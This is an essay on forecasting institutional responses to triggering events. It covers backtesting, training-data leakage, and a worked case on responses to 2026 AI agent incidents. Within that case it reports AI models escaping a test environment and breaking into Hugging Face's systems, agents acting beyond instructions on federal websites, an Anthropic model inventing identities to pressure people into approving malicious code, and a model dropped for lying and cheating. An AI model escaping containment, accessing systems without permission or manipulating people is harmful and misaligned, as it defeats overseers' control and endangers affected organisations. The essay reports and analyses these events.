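In one test, 24 models made a forecast, received one fact about turns 61 to 90 of a game, such as that a civilisation had lost three cities, and forecast again. When the fact mattered, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94% of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the new fact did not make them more accurate. The squared distance between their forecasts and the true probability averaged 0.119. Forecasting the base rate from other games and ignoring the fact gave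 0.064, and no model beat that. The models ran at their lowest reasoning settings and might do better at higher ones, but the result favours starting from an actor's baseline rate and adjusting it cautiously after a trigger.

Some evidence suggests that mistakes in simulated worlds also occur in the real one. In Freeciv, the models set the upper ends of their ranges too low. Outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25% of the time. In forecasts of historical US measles cases 20 weeks ahead, outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile 82% of the time.

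### Testing on the past

Because triggers are rare, forecasters may want to test a method on past events, which is called backtesting. The risk is that the forecaster already knows what happened, which is why Green gave participants disguised descriptions of old conflicts. Disguise is much less likely to work on a language model trained on most of the news.

Scoring only settled claims can make a reaction function look more accurate than it is. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical question, asked in 2021, about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a 2025 test of settled questions includes it, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, suppose a trigger fired 60 days ago and the window for the predicted response is 180 days. A claim can't be settled as a failure until the window closes, so any claim already settled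 must be a success. The author should leave out all claims whose windows are still open, including those that have already come true.

Questions written from old news are biased too, because journalists report what happened more often than what did not. One dataset included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand.

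Search engines also reveal later events, even when the user restricts the dates. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with Covid-19. A model that researches an old chip rule may find articles that rank highly because of how Beijing later responded. Liptay and colleagues avoid live search by giving their AI agents a frozen collection of 15 million documents.

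That does not affect what a model learned in training. The training cutoff dates that developers publish are approximate. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November, once it was told in the prompt that its knowledge ran to November. It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a visit. Using only events from after the model's release is safer. Li and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore what it learned later does not work. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) attributes this to models' inability to judge which of their knowledge is too recent.

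Even a faint memory can distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe a leaked forecast as a mixture:

P = (1 − w)H + wY

Here H is the honest forecast, Y is the outcome (0 or 1), and w is how strongly the memory pulls the forecast towards the outcome. Memory multiplies the error by 1 − w, and therefore the Brier score by (1 − w)². Suppose the honest forecast was 40% and the event happened. With w at 0.5, the forecast becomes 70% and the Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09. That drop is three quarters of what a perfect memory (w = 1) would produce. The distortion is greatest for surprising outcomes, which would otherwise be the best test of a method.

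Researchers commonly check whether a model's training data leaked the outcomes by comparing its scores before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie applied this check to five leading models using only questions settled after their cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. The check still indicated leakage in four of the five. A model's information becomes outdated after its cutoff, so its forecasts get worse with time even if nothing has leaked. Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone cannot separate the two effects, however many questions the backtest has. Separating them requires outside information, such as an exact cutoff date, at which leakage would show up as a sudden jump in the error, or a similar model that was not trained on the outcomes.

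Leakage usually makes a method look better than it is, so a backtest is more useful for rejecting methods than for approving them. A method that cannot beat the baseline rate on past triggers, even though it may have memorized the answers, is unlikely to beat it on new ones.

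## A worked case: responses to the AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, without human direction, OpenAI models got out of their isolated test environment and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Within three months, two leading developers had paused some of their training, the heads of rival companies had called for slower development, and the White House had signed an accord with the industry.

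The five claims below are worded as if written on 1 July 2026, but their author wrote them in December, knowing how each one turned out. They therefore illustrate the method but are not evidence that it can predict responses.

### The record

Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 21 July that its models were responsible. The day counts in the table start from that confirmation.

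| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | 2 | The White House says it is monitoring the incident; two members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 7 August | 17 | OpenAI says its unreleased model Astra may have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, and halts work on it that lacks stronger security |
| 18 August | 28 | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run is still on hold |
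| By 2 September | 43 | Anthropic discloses that it paused some training for several weeks |
| 12–13 September | 53–54 | Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk call for slower development |
| 25–26 September | 66–67 | OpenAI discloses further incidents and pauses training again |
| 28 September | 69 | OpenAI confirms that it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 29 September | 70 | Six companies sign the White House accord |
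| 30 November | 132 | Britain proposes an international compact to keep humans in control of AI |
| 3 December | 135 | A federal task force and AI companies set the first deadlines under the accord |

OpenAI announced its August steps in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Most of the other dates come from news reports, including *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) and *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

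Whether a prediction is correct can depend on the date from which its window is counted. OpenAI announced its first pause 28 days after its own confirmation but 33 days after Hugging Face's report. A prediction that OpenAI would announce a pause within 30 days would therefore be correct only if the window started at the confirmation.

### Five claims, as of 1 July

The trigger for all five claims is OpenAI publicly confirming that one of its models gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems without a person directing it to. No outsider could have known on 1 July which company it would be, so a real author would have written a set of claims for each leading developer. The claims about companies have a 60-day window, which closed on 19 September, and those about the US government have a 90-day window, which closed on 19 October. The state condition is that President Trump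 remains in office.

The first claim is that OpenAI announces a pause in training for safety reasons. It rests on OpenAI's published safety policy. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing development of any model that reached the Critical level. The commitment concerns what a model can do, so an escape during a test would not trigger it by itself. A forecaster might give a 40% chance that OpenAI finds within 60 days that a model is Critical or that its research systems are unsafe, a 90% chance that the policy still stands, and a 70% chance that OpenAI then pauses and says so. Multiplying these gives 25%. A 10% chance of a pause for some other reason in the remaining cases brings the total to 33%. OpenAI had never paused development over safety before, and about 15 periods of 60 days had passed since it first published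 the policy in December 2023, so the formula used for the chip log gives a baseline of 1/17, or 6%.

The author bases the forecast for its rival Anthropic on incentives. A company gains little by pausing because a competitor had an accident, and Anthropic had withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause in February. Anthropic would have a much better reason to pause if it found a similar incident of its own. The author estimates a 10% chance of such a discovery, and a 50% chance of a pause if it happens and 5% if it does not, which makes the overall chance of a pause about 10%. The baseline is again 6%.

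President Trump's recent behaviour suggests that he would not order compulsory testing of AI models before release. On 2 June he signed an order that created a voluntary testing framework, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The order asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) recounts how industry supporters delayed and altered the order so that reviews would not hold up releases. A President who had just chosen a voluntary scheme was unlikely to replace it within months, so the author puts the probability of a compulsory order at 4%. Five full 90-day periods of Trump's term had passed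 without such an order, for which the formula gives a baseline of 14%. The author replaces that baseline with 2% because 14% is far too high for a President so opposed to regulation.

A milder White House response was much more likely. The fourth claim is that the White House announces a voluntary safety agreement with at least three companies, separate from the framework ordered in June. Such an agreement lets a President look attentive without slowing anyone down, and companies prefer it to a law. The author puts the probability at 60%. At least one of the five earlier periods included a voluntary arrangement with the industry, the June order, so the baseline is 2/7, or 29%.

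The last claim is that Congress enacts a law making safety testing or incident reporting compulsory for the most capable models. Congress takes most of August off, members wanted to be at home campaigning in October, and Trump would have had to sign the bill. The author gives this a 2% probability, against a baseline of 1%.

| Claim | Outcome | Author | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a pause in training within 60 days | Yes | 33% (0.45) | 6% (0.88) |
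| Anthropic announces a pause in training within 60 days | Yes | 10% (0.81) | 6% (0.88) |
| The President orders compulsory testing within 90 days | No | 4% (0.00) | 2% (0.00) |
| The White House announces a voluntary agreement within 90 days | Yes | 60% (0.16) | 29% (0.50) |
| Congress enacts a law within 90 days | No | 2% (0.00) | 1% (0.00) |
| **Average Brier score** | | **0.28** | **0.45** |

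The author beats the baseline but does worse than answering 50% to everything, which would have scored 0.25. Even this result means little, because the author could easily have improved it by cheating slightly. If the author had put OpenAI's pause at 60% and Anthropic's at 40%, few readers would have objected, and the average would have fallen to 0.14. The author may equally have set the numbers too low in order to look honest. The five claims also share one trigger, so they are not independent.

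The table has no column for an unaided forecaster because nobody recorded an unaided estimate in time. A language model released before July and run without internet access could still supply one.

Scoring the steps separately is more useful than averaging them. Anthropic did find incidents of its own, so the author's 10% for that step scores 0.81, while the 50% for a pause afterwards scores 0.25. The main mistake was to treat an accident at one company as almost no evidence about the others. Rival developers train similar models in similar ways, so once one of them finds something alarming in its records, the rest have reason to check theirs.

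### Whether a proposal counts

The claim about Congress would have come true on day 2 if it had required only the introduction of a bill. The newsletter article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. The act would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. The sponsors cited the incident as an example, but the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face reported the incident.

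The text also seems to have been written without this incident in mind. Companies would have to report only certain events, such as those causing ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage, and only if the events happened outside structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known AI incident of the year, happened during a structured test of OpenAI's models, so the reporting duty probably would not have covered it.

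A prediction about a legislature should therefore specify more than the introduction of a bill, because members introduce bills all the time. A committee vote would be a reasonable middle point between a bill and a law.

Public calls for restraint are harder to classify, because a company can endorse slowing down without doing so. After the incident, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing development if necessary. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. The same difficulty applies to the September statements by Altman and Musk, which came within a day of Amodei's essay. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and released two more models within two weeks of Altman's statement, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because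 it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

An author can still forecast such statements by giving them an entry and a trigger separate from those for pauses. Altman and Musk were answering Amodei, who had several reasons to write. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin attributes the change in mood to the Hugging Face incident, evidence that people had tried to use AI for research related to biological weapons, and accumulating warnings from scientists.

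California's recommendations in November and Britain's proposed compact raise the same problem, and they came longer after the incidents. Neither binds an AI company. Britain's proposal would satisfy a claim that a head of government will propose an international agreement within 180 days, but not within 90. Even then, so much else happened in the 132 days between the July incidents and Britain's announcement that a hit would be very weak evidence of a reaction to them.

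### One trigger or several

Counting further incidents within the window as part of the first does not show which incident the actor was responding to.

Anthropic's pause is the clearest example. The company attributed it to two incidents reported in late July, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to an August news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the institute said that an Anthropic model had invented online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. Neither incident involved OpenAI. The day after OpenAI announced its own pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too.

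The claim about Anthropic counts as a success as worded, but it is no evidence that Anthropic reacts to accidents at OpenAI. The author should have included the state condition "Anthropic discloses no such incident of its own within the window", which would have voided the claim. The author's average over the four remaining claims would then have been 0.15, and the baseline's 0.35.

OpenAI's second pause presents the opposite problem, because the trigger's wording excludes a response that most people would want to count. The pause came on about day 66, after the first window had closed, so it needs its own trigger. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. Condon reports that at the Department of Education the agents found keys for accessing government data but collected only public information. The evaluator Transluce said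 that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the department's site, which OpenAI did not confirm. A strict referee would rule that the agents never gained unauthorised access and that the trigger was not met. A trigger worded as "acted outside its instructions on another organisation's systems" would have covered this case, but also a great many trivial ones.

The federal record is similarly unclear. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) states that on 9 October, day 80, the White House required AI companies to report security incidents, without specifying penalties, after an Anthropic model had accessed government networks without permission. The site is a weak source, and the claim about the President concerns testing, so the outcome stays at "no". Johnson's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*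 (2026) reports that on 14 October two senators were still pressing the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory. If the claim had covered "testing or incident reporting", the result would depend on whether the October announcement created a legal duty, and someone would have to find the text of the rule to check. Even then, the trigger would be Anthropic's incident, not OpenAI's.

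### What would have happened anyway

OpenAI attributed its first pause to the Hugging Face incident and, separately, to the evidence that Astra might be Critical. At the briefing on 18 August, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) stated that the company had paused certain training after the incident to harden its systems. Both statements can be true, but they suggest different lifts.

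The 6% baseline does not help choose between them, because it comes from years when OpenAI had no model like Astra. The right comparison would be a summer with Astra but without the break-in. Suppose Astra alone had a 70% chance of leading OpenAI to announce a pause. Then there is at most a 30% chance that the incident made the difference. The pause's start date would be better evidence than either statement. OpenAI concluded only on 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, so if the two-week pause began in July, Astra can hardly have been the cause. OpenAI's announcements give the pause's length but not its start date.

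The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is less clearly a response to the July incident. OpenAI dropped the model because of how it had behaved in the company's own tests, which might have happened without the incident. But OpenAI had said in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so the incident may have raised the standard that the model failed to meet. To tell whether it did, an outsider would need to know whether the model would have passed the old tests.

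In Washington, more of the response was already under way. The administration finalised its testing framework in August, but Trump had ordered it in June. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House still had not published it. Because Trump ordered the framework before July, the fourth claim excludes it and counts only the accord, which nobody had announced by then. The accord's signing is fairly good evidence that the summer's incidents, taken together, pushed the White House to act. It is also consistent with Trump wanting to do as little as possible. On 21 September he wrote that he was "not going to stifle Growth", and later that week he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

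The government also had little capacity to do more. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the federal office that assesses new AI models is tiny, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Compulsory testing would have needed a larger office.

### Four claims for 2027

These claims date from 5 December 2026, and nobody yet knows how they will turn out. The last column gives the result that should make the author abandon the reasoning behind each claim.

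| Trigger | Predicted response | Probability | Baseline | Result that refutes the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own target date of 15 January 2027 arrives | Anthropic has published a framework on the pace of AI development | 70% | 5% | No framework by the end of that day, even if Anthropic explains why |
| The new US Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 | No law making safety testing or incident reporting compulsory for leading developers takes effect or receives the President's signature by 30 June 2027 | 96% | 98% | Such a law, by signature or by overriding a veto |
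| In January or February 2027, Anthropic announces that it is extending its current delay in training | OpenAI announces within 30 days that it is delaying the training or release of a model for safety reasons | 10% | 3% | OpenAI announces such a delay |
| Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, OpenAI confirms that one of its models again gained access to another organisation's systems without permission | OpenAI announces within 30 days that it has paused training of at least one model | 60% | 3% | The 30 days pass with no such announcement |

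The first claim rests on a published commitment with an unusually clear date. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic set the target in a roadmap of 19 October and will give an explanation if it decides not to publish. It can therefore keep its word and still make the claim fail. The 5% baseline is a guess at how likely such a document would be in a similar period without a target. An early sign will come on 15 December, Anthropic's target for a proposal on government support for outside evaluators. If Anthropic meets that date, the author should raise the 70% to 80%, and if it misses, lower it to 50%. (Those figures average 70% if Anthropic has a two-thirds chance of meeting the December target.)

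Publishing a document is much easier than slowing research. A companion claim puts the chance at only 25% that the framework will specify, by 15 January, an observable condition under which Anthropic will slow its own research whatever its competitors do. Anthropic dropped a promise of that kind in February.

The forecast for Congress comes from counting who can block a law. Democrats take control of both houses in January, and the author gives a 30% chance that the House passes a suitable bill by the end of June. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican help. Some is available, since Mike Rounds, one of the two senators who wrote to the administration in October, is a Republican. The author gives the Senate a 30% chance of passing the bill if the House does, and Trump a 40% chance of signing it if both do. Multiplying the three gives a 3.6%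 chance of a law, or about 96% for no law. This is slightly below the baseline of 98% because the election made a law more likely. Each step should be scored separately, since "no law" will probably come true even if the reasoning is poor. If the House passes nothing by June, the 30% looks a little too high. If both houses pass a bill and Trump vetoes it, the author was too pessimistic about Congress but right about the President.

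The record of 2026 suggests a state condition for OpenAI's response to a longer delay at Anthropic. OpenAI's two pauses and Anthropic's first one followed incidents at the company that paused. The claim therefore applies only if OpenAI discloses no incident of its own in the 60 days before Anthropic's announcement or the 30 days after. Otherwise, a pause that OpenAI would have made anyway could look like a reaction to its rival. OpenAI announced no pause in about 30 periods of 30 days before July 2026, which gives a baseline of 1/32, or 3%.

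Someone who shares Amodei's belief that good examples spread might put the chance of a matching delay at 50%, compared with the author's 10%. If OpenAI delays, the result favours the 50% estimate by 5 to 1. If it does not, the result favours the 10% estimate by 1.8 to 1 (90 to 50). If Anthropic resumes training on schedule, the claim is void.

The last claim draws on OpenAI's own short log. If only the July incident counts, OpenAI has paused after its one trigger, and the formula gives 67%. If September's counts too, OpenAI has paused after both, and the formula gives 75%. OpenAI has also said that it expects to "hit pause" again. The author lowers the forecast to 60% because OpenAI has since built monitoring that can stop a single run quickly, which makes a wider pause less necessary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that staff should stop the activity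 behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These stops do not count as a response. If they did, the claim could hardly fail, because OpenAI might soon be pausing something every week.
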